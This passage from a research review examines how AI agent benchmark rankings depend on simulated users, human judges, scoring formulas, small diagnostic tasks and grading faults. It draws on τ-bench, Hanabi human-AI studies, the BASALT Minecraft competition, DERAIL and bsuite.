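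The result also depends on which people take part. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained significant after adjusting for age, education, AI experience and task difficulty. The calibration error was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

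### One agent with seven customers

Jain and Sandhu repeated the experiment, changing only the customer, but used a much newer agent, GPT-5.5, and later versions of the τ-bench tasks in four areas. Seven language models played the customer. The agent's average success rate ranged from .644 with GPT-5.4-mini to .796 with Gemini-3.5-Flash. On retail tasks alone, its success rate ranged from .588 to .886.

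Each model attempted each task only once. If the runs were independent, the difference between the highest and lowest averages would be nearly five times its standard error, so luck can't explain the whole range. Smaller differences between the seven customers are less certain.

The experiment also measured how well the customers followed their instructions. A language model wrote several criteria for each task, and a conversation passed only if the customer met them all. The most common failure was giving information too early. One customer began by saying "I'm John Smith, by the way" and giving a phone number, although the script required the customer to wait for the agent to ask.

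The agent's success rate was only about 4 points lower on average when this kind of failure occurred. The failure did change what the agent had to do, since the agent made about one fewer tool call in successful conversations with customers who gave information early. If one agent always asks for the details it needs and another often forgets, a simulated customer who volunteers everything could create a ceiling effect by making the two look equally good.

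Jain and Sandhu say they measure how closely simulated customers follow the script, not how much they resemble real people. A real customer may also begin with a name and a phone number. But the earlier τ-bench experiment with 451 people found that simulated customers gave complete information sooner than people did, so some of these lapses probably make the simulation less realistic.

This study and *Lost in Simulation* both show that the choice of customer changes scores, but because they test one agent at a time, they can't show whether it reverses a ranking.

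A shift in scores matters when researchers compare results from different simulations, even if it leaves the ranking intact. Suppose a laboratory tests a new agent with GPT-5.4-mini as the customer and reports a success rate of .70. The new agent did better than GPT-5.5, which scored .644 with the same simulated customer, but it would look worse if compared with the .796 that GPT-5.5 scored with Gemini-3.5-Flash as the customer.

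### Nine agents and six simulated users

A test of rankings needs several agents as well as several simulated users. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, used nine agents that help people make things such as web apps, games and logos. They had each of six simulators play the users' parts from 351 recorded sessions with real people. The simulators received a description of the user or the goal, but they had to respond to whatever the agent did.

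The ranking to match came from about 1,000 other sessions with real users for each agent. A language model labelled the users' reactions in both the real and the simulated sessions, and the researchers calculated:

satisfaction = acceptances + stops − corrections − rejections

They adjusted the total for the number of reactions and ranked the agents by the result. To compare two rankings they used *Kendall's τ*, which has nothing to do with the benchmark τ-bench. It looks at every pair of agents:

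τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Nine agents make 36 pairs. The best simulator reached τ = 0.67, meaning it put 30 pairs in the same order as the real users and 6 in the opposite order. A simulator based on the language model Sonnet 5 reached 0.44, with 26 pairs in the same order and 10 in the opposite order. A random ranking would do as well as the best simulator less than 1% of the time, and as well as the Sonnet 5 simulator about 6% of the time.

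The best simulator came from SimulatorArena, a 2025 project by Dou and colleagues on maths tutoring and document creation. According to Seshadri and colleagues, the project used profiles of simulated users to improve agreement with human ratings. The simulator's success with web apps and logos suggests that a simulator can be useful outside the tasks it was designed for. But it still ranked one in six pairs of agents in the wrong order, and it ranked only four more pairs correctly than the Sonnet 5 simulator did.

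Zhou and colleagues also measured how closely the simulated users resembled real ones, both as a group and individually. The group measure covers habits such as message length and reactions to errors. The individual measure checks whether each simulated user keeps the original person's goal, requirements and manner. All scores run from 0 to 100, and the ranking-agreement score also accounts for the gaps between agents.

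| Simulated user | Agreement on agents | Likeness to users as a group | Likeness to the individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimulatorArena | 57 | 79 | 74 |
| Sonnet 5 with a user profile | 47 | 87 | 83 |
| Terra with a user profile | 42 | 73 | 84 |
| Luna with a user profile | 40 | 72 | 78 |
| τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench | 33 | 82 | 74 |
| MIMESIS-9B | 27 | 82 | 61 |

The simulator that behaved most like real users as a group was not the one whose ranking of the agents best matched theirs. Across the six simulators, the Spearman correlation between how closely a simulator resembles the group and how well it agrees with real users about the agents is about zero. The correlation is about 0.5 for resemblance to individual users, but six simulators are too few to rule out chance. Natural behaviour doesn't guarantee good rankings, so researchers who want to use a simulated user to compare agents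 need to test its rankings too.

### How a simulated user can hide a difference between agents

A simulated user that accepts incomplete work can distort rankings by making a weak agent look as good as a strong one. In one of the replays, the user wanted a name, description, logo and banner for a YouTube channel. One agent delivered image files for the logo and banner, while another delivered only text prompts that the user could paste into an image generator. The simulated user called both packages "perfect".

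Simulated users can also do part of the agent's job. A real user who wanted an aiming overlay for a video game complained that it was "just like not updating". In the replay, the simulated user named the faulty line of code and explained how to fix it. Messages from the simulator based on Terra contained code about three and a half times as often as real users' messages did. Such help may matter most to an agent that can't find the fault itself, which would narrow the gap between it and a better agent.

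Zhou and colleagues deliberately introduced ten faults into simulated users to find out whether existing checks would catch problems of this kind. In one test, they told the simulated user to favour a particular agent, excuse its errors and praise it more warmly. Earlier research had found that language models tend to prefer their own output when they act as judges, so a simulated user might favour an agent built on the same model.

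The favouritism changed the scores and ranks of the agents concerned, but it lowered Kendall's τ by only 0.04. Three existing sets of checks failed to detect it. A small drop in τ can still matter to someone choosing an agent. If the top two of nine agents swap places, the winner changes, but τ changes by less than 0.06 because only one pair changes order.

The human ranking in this study is partly artificial. The same language model labelled the reactions of real and simulated users, so a consistent mistake, such as reading polite criticism as approval, could make the two rankings agree for the wrong reason. The formula also gives a point when a user stops, whether they have finished the job or given up. Asking the real users which agent they preferred would avoid both problems.

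## Does the ranking change when people judge the agents instead of a coded score?

Researchers can also ask people which agent they prefer. In the card game Hanabi, people have played with agents and then rated them as partners, and these ratings can be compared with the game's score. In the BASALT competitions, people watched videos of agents working alone in Minecraft on tasks that had no coded score.

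### Why Hanabi tests cooperation

Hanabi players work together to build five piles of cards, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. In the two-player version, each player holds five cards that only the partner can see. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of eight shared hint tokens to point out all the partner's cards of one colour or number. Discarding a card restores one token, and three wrongly played cards end the game. The score is the sum of the top cards on the piles, up to 25.

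A player can infer more from a hint than its literal content. Suppose the game has just begun, so any 1 is playable, and one player points out a single red card in the partner's hand. The hint gives only the colour, but because hints are scarce, a human partner may assume it is meant to be useful and conclude that the card is probably a red 1. If the other player is an agent that uses the same hint to mean "discard this", the human may play a card that the agent wanted discarded.

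Agents trained with copies of themselves often develop private codes. In *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), learned agents from separate training runs scored only slightly above zero when they played together. A high score with a copy doesn't guarantee a high score with people either. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) collects published results in which a learned agent called SAD+AUX averaged 24.0 with a copy and 9.2 with people, while the rule-based Intentional AI averaged 12.6 with a copy and 15.0 with people. The ranking reverses even though the scoring stays the same. The comparison is rough, however, because the results come from separate experiments with different players and decks.

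Pairs of people on one Hanabi website average 17 points, according to *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021). That figure is rough too, because online players often abandon a game once a perfect score is out of reach.

### Similar scores, different preferences

Siu and colleagues paired 29 people with two agents. One, SmartBot, follows hand-written rules based on common human conventions. The other was trained by reinforcement learning with other-play, the training method that discourages arbitrary codes. The researchers expected people to score higher with the Other-Play agent and to prefer it, because its training prepares it for unfamiliar partners.

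After a practice game, each person played three games with each agent without knowing which was which. About half played with SmartBot first. Everyone rated the agent after each game and compared the two agents at the end.

The agents' scores did not differ significantly (p = .71). This doesn't prove that the agents were equally good, since the study was small and the decks varied in difficulty. People's preferences were much clearer. They favoured SmartBot on seven of the eight final questions, including which agent they preferred, trusted and understood more, and which was the better player. Only the question about mental workload had no clear answer, and a low workload didn't always reflect well on the agent. Some people found the Other-Play agent undemanding because they had given up on working with it. One complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

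Four of the highest-scoring participants did much better with the agent they liked less:

| Participant | Total with Other-Play | Total with SmartBot | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 57 | 28 | SmartBot, strongest possible answer |
| 20 | 70 | 35 | SmartBot, strongest possible answer |
| 19 | 68 | 48 | SmartBot, strongest possible answer |
| 2 | 68 | 54 | SmartBot, second-strongest answer |

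Siu and colleagues singled these people out for their high scores, so they aren't typical. But they show that someone can score twice as many points with one agent and still strongly prefer the other.

The 19 more experienced players rated Other-Play much lower than the 10 less experienced players did, but the two groups gave SmartBot similar ratings. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which doesn't work with a partner whose moves they can't interpret. Other-Play is also designed for a partner trained to play with strangers, whereas human players usually agree on conventions beforehand and discuss the game afterwards. Some Other-Play agents use a colour hint to tell the partner to discard the fifth card, a convention that a person could learn only by watching many games.

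With one agent of each kind, the study could not show whether people dislike learned agents in general or only this one.

### Which measurements predict a good rating?

*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) answered that question with a larger study, in which 241 people each played with two agents from a set of eight. Each person played four games with each agent, the first as practice, and then rated the agent. The teamwork rating was the sum of six of these answers, on points such as trust and predictability.

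The agents had also played with one another, which gives two scores to compare with people's opinions:

| Agent | Score with a copy | Score with other kinds of agent | Teamwork rating from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 23.9 | 16.4 | Low |
| Any-Play | 23.1 | 16.1 | Low |
| Off-belief learning, three versions | 21.3 to 24.2 | 12.5 to 14.8 | Among the highest |
| SmartBot | 23.3 | 10.4 | Similar to Other-Play |

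Off-belief learning is also reinforcement learning, so people don't object to agents just because they are learned. Its first version relies almost entirely on what the cards and hints literally show, and each later version assumes a partner who plays like the version before. People may find such an agent easier to understand because it doesn't start from private conventions.

The ranking of Other-Play and the off-belief agents reverses between the third column, which reports points scored with program partners, and the fourth, which reports the opinions of human partners. Because both the partners and the measure changed, the table can't show which change caused the reversal. The third column also depends on which agents were in the pool, and several were closely related to Other-Play.

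SmartBot's rating is harder to reconcile with the earlier study. People rated SmartBot and Other-Play similarly, whereas participants in the 2021 study clearly preferred SmartBot. Siu and colleagues still regard the similar ratings as largely consistent with their 2021 result. The difference may be due to experience, since most players in the 2021 study were experienced, and the less experienced ones rated the two agents about equally.

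The researchers then calculated how well various measurements predict the teamwork rating. One of the eight agents, RandomBot, makes random legal moves, so they did the calculation with and without it:

| Measurement | Correlation with teamwork rating | Without RandomBot |
|---|---|---|
| Score with people | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Score with a copy | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Score with other kinds of agent | 0.37 | 0.05 |
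| Variety of actions | −0.09 | 0.30 |
| Discarding a card known to be playable | −0.45 | −0.20 |

Without RandomBot, a straight-line prediction from the score with people accounts for only 4% of the variation in ratings (the square of the correlation). This weak link is more surprising because participants earned a dollar for each point of their average score, so they had a reason to value a partner who helped them score.

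It is less certain that the other measurements predict ratings better. Siu and colleagues point out that an agent's score with a copy predicts ratings better than its score with people does, but that holds only if RandomBot is included. For variety of actions, leaving out RandomBot changes the sign of the correlation. The measurements taken without people have one value per agent, so without RandomBot each has only seven data points, however many people gave ratings. Anything that happened to set the off-belief agents apart from the others would look like a predictor.

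The evidence about obvious mistakes is stronger because it comes from individual moves. Players could press a button whenever their partner's move seemed questionable. Of the presses that followed a played card, 43% were for cards that the agent should have known were unplayable. The researchers estimate that teamwork ratings fall by 9 points, about a quarter of the scale, for each extra percentage point of discards that are known to be playable. This estimate extrapolates beyond their data, since no agent except RandomBot made this mistake more than about 0.5% of the time.

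### A standard questionnaire

Researchers often write their own questions for studies of this kind, which makes the ratings hard to compare. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) developed two questionnaires for general use and tested them in three studies with 409 people. One measures how cooperative a partner seemed in a single task. Respondents rate 14 statements, such as "I had the feeling that the agent made clear what it wanted to achieve", from 1 (completely disagree) to 6 (completely agree). The other has nine statements and measures the sense of being a team, including the respondent's own contribution to the team.

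In one of the three studies, 94 students played Hanabi with another person, a rule-based agent and a learned agent, two games with each. On average, they rated the human partner 4.1 for cooperativity, the rule-based agent 3.7 and the learned agent 2.4. The students found out whether their partner was human after the games but before filling in the questionnaire, which might partly explain the human partners' small lead but can't explain the gap between the two artificial agents.

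That gap is good evidence that the questionnaire detects differences between partners, but weak evidence about learned agents in general. Attig and colleagues chose a learned agent that had trained only with the rule-based one, and agents trained with a single partner usually play badly with anyone else. The questionnaire answers also correlated strongly with ratings of the partner's competence, at 0.84 for human partners and 0.67 for the learned agent. People may therefore find it hard to separate how cooperative a partner is from how well it plays.

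### Minecraft tasks without a score

For many jobs nobody can write a good coded score, so people's judgement has to be the test. BASALT's organisers chose four such jobs in Minecraft, a game with so many possible goals that an agent can't easily guess the right one:

- Find a cave without digging down to it, within 3 minutes.
- Build a beautiful waterfall and take a scenic picture of it, within 5 minutes.
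- Build an animal pen next to a village house and get at least two animals of the same kind into it without harming the village, within 5 minutes.
- Build a house in the style of the village, again without harming it, and give a brief tour, within 12 minutes.

A program could check whether there is a waterfall, but it would be much harder to write one that checks whether the waterfall is beautiful or whether a house matches its neighbours.

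The teams received these descriptions, along with recordings of people doing the tasks, and could use any method. After the deadline, judges compared videos of two agents attempting the same task from the same starting point, and chose the better attempt or called a draw. In 2021 the judges were a small group of contractors (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022, *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*). In 2022 the organisers used 65 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023, *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*).

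### From comparisons to ratings

The organisers converted the judges' choices into ratings with TrueSkill, a system that Herbrich, Minka and Graepel published in 2006. It gives each agent an estimated skill μ and an uncertainty σ. If we ignore draws, which TrueSkill handles with a slightly longer formula, the chance that A beats B is:

P(A beats B) = Φ(t), where t = (μ_A − μ_B) / c and c² = 2β² + σ_A² + σ_B²

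Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and β measures how much an agent's performance varies from one match to the next. If A wins, its estimated skill rises by:

(σ_A² / c) × φ(t) / Φ(t)

where φ(t) is the height of the standard bell curve at t. B's estimate falls by the same formula with σ_B in place of σ_A.

Suppose two new agents, A and B, start with the usual values, μ = 25, σ = 8.33 and β = 4.17. Then c is 13.2, t is 0, and a win for A moves each estimate by 4.2 points, to 29.2 for A and 20.8 for B. Both uncertainties fall to 7.2. TrueSkill now gives A a 76% chance of winning a rematch. If A wins again, the estimates move by only 1.8 points, because the result was likely. If B wins, they move by 5.7 points, which puts B ahead.

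Each task had its own ratings, so the organisers had to combine four ratings into one. They first converted each rating to:

(rating − average rating on the task) / max(standard deviation on the task, 1)

They then averaged the four results. Dividing by the standard deviation stops a task with widely spread ratings from dominating the average. The minimum of 1 stops small chance differences from counting heavily when all the agents perform alike.

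### Who won in 2021

Ten teams submitted agents for all four tasks. These are the combined scores of the top three and of the behavioural cloning baseline that the organisers had supplied:

| Team | Average | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAIROS | 0.67 | −0.23 | 2.81 | 0.15 | −0.06 |
| obsidian | 0.61 | 1.07 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| NotYourRL | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 1.59 | 0.03 |
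| Baseline | −0.21 | −0.26 | −0.43 | −0.04 | −0.12 |

The top three teams each came first on a different task, and their approaches were quite different. KAIROS combined hand-written routines with a navigation policy learned from demonstrations and an image classifier trained on about 82,000 labelled pictures. Obsidian used imitation learning with a memory. NotYourRL also submitted an imitation agent, after trying to add a reward learned from comparisons generated by a simple rule. The learned reward predicted the rule's choices over 80% of the time but didn't visibly improve the agent.

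KAIROS would have looked far superior on a benchmark with only the waterfall task, but would have ranked below obsidian and NotYourRL on one with only the cave task. The order of the top three is also uncertain. Only 0.12 separates first from third on the four-task average. Each rating had an uncertainty of about 0.7, so that average would have an uncertainty of up to 0.35 if the errors are independent. Shah and colleagues accept that a second round of judging might have reordered the top three.

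The formula for combining tasks also affected the ranking. Without the minimum of 1, obsidian would have won and KAIROS would have come fourth. The organisers had good reason to include the minimum. Nobody had made much progress on building a house, so the scores for that task were close together near the bottom, and the differences between them were probably noise.

### How far did hand-written parts help?

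The organisers hoped that counting all four tasks would encourage general methods over routines written for one task, but the winner used such routines in both years. KAIROS programmed its agent to end the cave task whenever the image classifier was confident that the agent was in a cave. Judges also voted the KAIROS agent the most human-like in a separate comparison, so people watching a video may not notice that parts of the agent's behaviour are scripted.

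In 2022 the organisers supplied VPT, a model that had already learned to move around Minecraft from videos, for teams to build on. The winning team, GoUp, divided each task into parts that it could program and parts that needed machine learning:

| Player | Average | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert 2 | 2.43 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 |
| Human expert 1 | 2.17 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 |
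| GoUp | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 |
| UniTeam | 0.13 | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Cloning baseline | −0.32 | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 |
| Random agent | −1.35 | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 |

GoUp's agent used scripts, or fixed sequences of actions, to build the pillars, walls and door of its house, and no other team came close on that task. It used learned parts to find the building site, including a network trained on 10,000 pictures of flat and uneven ground. Nobody tested the agent without its scripts, so we can't say how many points they contributed. With both scripts and learned parts, the agent won but still scored well below the human experts.

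Two other teams, KAIROS and KABasalt, worked on learning from human comparisons, which the competition was meant to encourage. They averaged −0.36 and −0.38, slightly below the cloning baseline. Both received research prizes, which the organisers had created to reward interesting ideas regardless of score. Judging agents only on results can't ensure that they learned from people.

In *BEDD*, a dataset that includes the 2022 judgements, Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) analyse the judges' answers to more specific questions. GoUp's agent came closer than the other agents to the human players' rate of creating waterfalls, but it struggled to choose a good location and take a good picture. A program that checked only whether a waterfall existed would therefore have rated the agent closer to the human experts than the judges did.

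### Objections to human judges

Human judges are expensive. The 2022 judgements took 273 hours and cost $14,849, or about $4.87 for each of the 3,049 comparisons kept. But the organisers had overestimated how long each comparison would take, so the workers earned nearly three times the intended $15 an hour. Later researchers can also reuse the results. Each of the 17 agents in the dataset appeared in about 90 comparisons per task, so adding one new agent with the same number of comparisons would cost around $1,750. Simulated judges could be cheaper during development, but the benchmark's rules require human judges for the final evaluation.

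The results are also hard to repeat. A TrueSkill rating is relative to the other agents in the group, so nobody can tell from the ratings alone whether the 2022 winner was better than the 2021 winner. Different groups of judges may also behave differently. Judges called a draw in 80% of comparisons in 2021, but in only 28% to 44% in 2022, depending on the task. Milani and colleagues note that the agents had improved, but that the change of judges may also explain the difference. Publishing the videos, judgements and test worlds makes later comparisons more consistent, although teams can then tune their agents to those worlds.

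Judges can also be careless or biased. The 2022 organisers required a short Minecraft quiz and a written reason for every choice, and they discarded 417 answers (12%) as low quality. The random agent is another check because sensible judges should rate it poorly on everything except avoiding harm to the village. These checks catch people who click at random, but not biases that many judges share, such as a preference for agents that look busy.

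The lack of a coded score may have discouraged teams. BASALT had about 300 registered participants and 271 submissions in 2021, while its sister competition, which had a coded reward, had about 450 participants and 1,190 submissions. Shah and colleagues suspect one reason was that teams couldn't easily tell whether a change had improved their agent. They also blame a confusing submission system, so the missing reward may not explain the whole difference. In 2022 the organisers added an introductory task, making a diamond shovel, that had a coded reward. Submissions rose to 504, which the organisers attribute partly to the new task.

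BASALT's judges only watched, which is the most important objection for agents that work with people. Watching is a reasonable way to judge a house or a waterfall, since a customer would also judge the finished work, but a spectator doesn't experience giving a partner a hint and seeing it ignored. Showing recordings of the Hanabi games to people who hadn't played in them would test how much this matters. If the spectators also preferred SmartBot to Other-Play, watching videos might be an acceptable substitute for playing, even for judging teammates.

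### What the 2023 dataset contains

*BEDD* also includes 13,928 videos of people attempting the four tasks, with a record of every key press and mouse movement. Milani and colleagues count an attempt as successful if the player ended it deliberately, a rough measure that 95% of attempts met. In 67 recordings, the player found a cave but kept exploring instead of stopping, and an agent that imitates these players may learn to do the same.

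On average, people needed one minute to find a cave and six and a half minutes to build a house. The researchers suggest using such averages, along with counts of movements and mouse clicks, to monitor an agent during training. They warn against training an agent to match these figures, because it could do so without completing the task.

The judgements will become less useful as agents improve. If a new agent beats all the older agents nearly every time, only its comparisons with the two human experts will show much about how good it is.

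### A reversal or a new measure?

Comparing scores and preferences from the same games isolates the effect of the measure. In the 2021 Hanabi study, two agents tied on score, but people found them very different and clearly preferred one. Missing such a difference is the mildest of the criticisms of simple tests. A reversal would require people to score significantly higher with one agent but prefer the other. Four participants individually fit that description, but the group as a whole did not.

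BASALT can't show a reversal on its own because it has no coded score to compare with the judgements. Its diamond shovel task does have one, but comparing against that task would change both the task and the measure. The dataset allows a better test because judges had to say whether each player created a waterfall, which a program could also check, and which player was better overall. Ranking all 17 agents by each answer would show whether the simple check and the overall judgements put different agents first. A reversal at the top looks unlikely, since GoUp's agent was good at creating waterfalls and also had the highest waterfall score of any team.

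## When is a small, simple task the better test?

A realistic test can show that an agent does badly without showing why. If an agent that learns from people builds a poor house in Minecraft, the cause could be bad settings, too little exploration or unhelpful demonstrations. In *DERAIL*, Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) object that realistic benchmarks for learning from people are slow, unreliable and unable to isolate failures. They recommend adding small diagnostic tasks that each test one thing, like unit tests in software.

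### Tasks that isolate a fault

DERAIL's RiskyPath task has only four situations. The agent can take a safe route that reaches the goal in two moves, or a shortcut that is equally likely to lead to the goal or a trap. Each step at the goal earns 1 point, and each step in the trap loses 100. If we count the start as the first of five steps, the safe route earns 3 points, a lucky shortcut earns 4 and an unlucky one loses 400. The shortcut's average score is −198.

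This task exposes a flaw in maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, an older method that infers a reward from demonstrations. The method assumes that

P(run) ∝ exp(total reward of the run)

This formula treats luck as something the demonstrator can choose, so it makes them about 2.7 times as likely to produce the lucky shortcut as the safe route. The method did poorly on RiskyPath, while a later version that handles chance correctly did well.

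Another pair of tasks tests for the bias towards long or short episodes that Kostrikov and colleagues described. Every step earns 1 point in one task and loses 1 point in the other, so the agent should keep going in the first and stop early in the second. Freire and colleagues ran three implementations of the imitation method GAIL. Two of them matched the expert when long episodes were better and did worse than random when short ones were better. The third did the opposite. A benchmark with only one of these tasks would have given a clear but misleading ranking of the three implementations.

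Two further tasks give opposite rankings of learning from demonstrations and learning from comparisons. In Branching, the agent must choose correctly between two options ten times in a row, so random play finds the reward about once in 1,024 attempts. Methods that learn from demonstrations can copy the expert's route, but a method that learns from comparisons has to find the goal first, and it often failed. In InitShift, the agent starts on a branch of a small tree that the expert never visits, so the demonstrations don't help, and only the method that learned from comparisons succeeded.

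Neither task shows which kind of feedback is better in general. But the reason for each result is clear, so a researcher can check whether that reason applies to a planned use. For example, a robot that will often start in positions its demonstrators never encountered may have the problem seen in InitShift.

### Repairing a preference learner

The same suite revealed a flaw in an implementation of Christiano and colleagues' method for learning from comparisons. Some training runs matched the expert, while others did little better than random. Oddly, in a grid task where the agent also receives meaningless random numbers, it did better on average with 50 of these numbers than with 5. The extra randomness seemed to help by making the agent's behaviour more varied, which hinted that too little variety was causing the poor runs.

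Freire and colleagues suggest that the problem arises because the teacher compares clips of the agent's own behaviour, and the agent does whatever its learned reward currently favours. If the agent happens to reach an excellent situation that it has never seen, the learned reward there is arbitrary, and probably lower than in a familiar, fairly good one. The agent therefore learns to avoid the excellent situation. The teacher then sees no clips of it, so the mistake persists.

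They tried three repairs. The first slowed the agent's learning so that its behaviour stayed varied for longer, the second made it act at random 10% of the time while recording clips, and the third gave it a bonus for situations that were rare in the comparisons. All three raised scores on Branching, though slower learning helped only modestly. Random actions worked best overall, scoring about the same as the original or better on every task. The bonus did poorly on two tasks with many possible situations, probably because the agent explored too much. On a large benchmark with a single score, the bonus's benefit and harm might have cancelled out.

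The teacher was a program that looked up the hidden reward, and the researchers tested the repairs on the same tasks where they had found the flaw. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much the repairs would help with human teachers. The flaw should still occur with human teachers, though, because a person can't correct a mistake about clips they never see.

### Tests that grow harder by degrees

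A small task can be too easy or too hard to show differences between methods. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) therefore offers many of its tasks in a range of sizes, so that researchers can see the size at which each method stops working.

In their memory task, the agent sees a signal of +1 or −1 at the first step and has to repeat it at the last. An agent with a recurrent network did well on tasks of up to 30 steps but no better than chance on longer ones. The cause was easy to identify because the agent's training also looked back only 30 steps. DQN, a standard algorithm without a memory, failed whenever the task was longer than one step.

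Deep Sea tests exploration on a grid with N rows and N columns. The agent moves down one row each step and chooses left or right. Each move right carries a penalty of 0.01/N, but an agent that goes right every time earns 1 point at the end. Random play finds this reward with probability 2⁻ᴺ, which is about one in a thousand for N = 10 and one in 10¹⁵ for N = 50. Of the three algorithms that Osband and colleagues compared, only bootstrapped DQN, a variant designed to explore, performed well on large grids. On the rest of the suite it scored much like ordinary DQN, so a benchmark that needed little exploration would have shown little difference between the two.

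A full evaluation of DQN on the suite cost less than $6 in computer time at 2019 prices.

### Do small tasks reproduce the results of large ones?

Besides isolating one ability, a small task might predict which method will do best on a larger one. In *Revisiting Rainbow*, Obando-Ceron and Castro (2020) tested this by repeating a well-known comparison between DQN and Rainbow, an algorithm that adds six improvements to DQN. They estimate that the original experiments took 34,200 hours on a graphics processor, since each of 57 Atari games needed five runs of about five days. They instead used four classic control problems, such as balancing a pole, which took less than two hours each on an ordinary processor, and five miniature Atari games, which took 12 to 14 hours per agent on a graphics processor.

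Combining all the improvements still produced a better agent overall, which was the original study's main conclusion. But one improvement, predicting the whole distribution of future rewards instead of the average, was less reliable than in the original study. Adding it to DQN could lower scores, as it did on the miniature version of Freeway. The best way to represent this distribution also depended on the tasks. Rainbow's original version did better on the control problems, while a newer version did better on most of the miniature games. Someone who tested only on the control problems could have picked the wrong version.

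DQN normally trains with the Huber loss, a formula that limits the influence of large errors. Obando-Ceron and Castro found that ordinary squared error worked much better on all the small tasks, then tested it on 60 Atari games. There, squared error with Adam, a newer training procedure, did far better than the usual combination of the Huber loss and an older procedure, RMSProp. With RMSProp, however, the Huber loss still tended to do better, so the advantage of squared error depended on the training procedure.

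Small tasks also make it practical to repeat an experiment many times. The first ten runs on the control problems were inconclusive, so the researchers increased the number to 100, which narrows a confidence interval to about a third of its width. Running a single full-size Atari game 100 times would take about 500 days on one processor.

None of these experiments involved people, and every task had a coded reward. The results support using small tasks in place of large ones for some comparisons, but they provide no evidence about replacing people with programs.

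### What a failure proves and a pass does not

The best argument for simple tests is that failing one is more conclusive than passing one. If a realistic task requires some ability, a method that lacks it will fail both that task and a simple test of the ability. A method that passes the simple test has shown only one of the abilities the task requires.

Suppose one in five candidate methods would work in practice, and 95% of those pass a simple test, as do 60% of the rest. A pass then raises a method's chance of working from 20% to 28%, while a failure lowers it to 3%. The failure is much more informative, as long as the ability being tested is necessary in practice and nothing else causes methods to fail the test.

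An agent may not need the ability that a small task tests. DQN failed the tests of memory and exploration, yet it was a landmark success on Atari. A booking agent that forgets the customer's flight number may still do well if it can look the number up. In the example above, if the methods that work in practice passed only 60% of the time, like the others, the test would provide no information. Osband and colleagues recognise that if an agent with better exploration doesn't improve on a large challenge, exploration may not have been what was holding it back.

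A failure may also come from something other than the method or skill being tested. On one DERAIL task, which asks the agent to follow a curve, one implementation of the imitation method AIRL came close to the expert while another did worse than random. The poor result counts against that implementation or its default settings, but not against AIRL in general. On InitShift, the methods that learned from demonstrations failed because the demonstrations lacked the necessary information, which a few recordings from other starting points might have supplied. A low score on a test of teamwork can likewise result from unfamiliar situations, such as those in the Button Game.

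Freire and colleagues are more optimistic about passing. They argue that passing every task in a suite that covers a broad range of abilities gives confidence that an algorithm will do well on general tasks. Their experiments don't test this claim, and there is reason to doubt it. They chose the tasks partly from their own experience and partly from known flaws, so we can't expect the suite to catch a problem nobody has noticed yet. Their demonstrations also came from optimal programs, which don't pause to think or change strategy halfway through as people do.

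Researchers can use a small, simple task to eliminate methods, but not to rank the ones that pass. If two methods both pass, either could work better with people.

### Realistic tests can also pick the wrong winner

A realistic test may not rank the remaining methods correctly. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) describes a grading fault that affected 4,320 conversations on τ-bench's retail tasks. The benchmark's grading function carries out the correct solution in the same database to find out what the database should look like at the end, and it doesn't undo the changes. This causes no trouble in the benchmark's own program, which never reads the database again. But Chen's program graded each conversation separately afterwards, so it often compared the correct solution with itself.

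| Agent | Success with faulty grading | Success after correction |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | about 64% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% |

The fault had created a ceiling effect that left the top two agents too close to separate. After the correction, Qwen3.7-Plus led DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash by 8.8 points (95% interval 2.0 to 15.6). DeepSeek's original lead was well within the range of chance, so this doesn't prove that the ranking reversed. The two leading Qwen agents are also too close to separate after the correction. But anyone who had picked the agent with the highest original score would have picked one clearly worse than Qwen3.7-Plus. Chen points out that grading the same finished conversation twice and comparing the verdicts would have caught the fault.

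Realistic tasks can also be too easy to pass by accident. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study of ten agent benchmarks that found flawed tasks in seven. Agents that did nothing passed 38% of one set of airline tasks, much as a simulated hopper can score points by standing still.

Rankings can also depend on the *harness*, the program around a language model that controls what the model sees, which tools it can use and when it continues. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) combined five models with four harnesses on three benchmarks and found that the ranking of the models reversed between harnesses. For four of the five models, the best harness also changed from one benchmark to another. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how well rankings of the same models agreed across harnesses. Agreement ranged from 0.15 on a set of web-browsing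 tasks to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, though the web-browsing estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from almost zero to 0.58.

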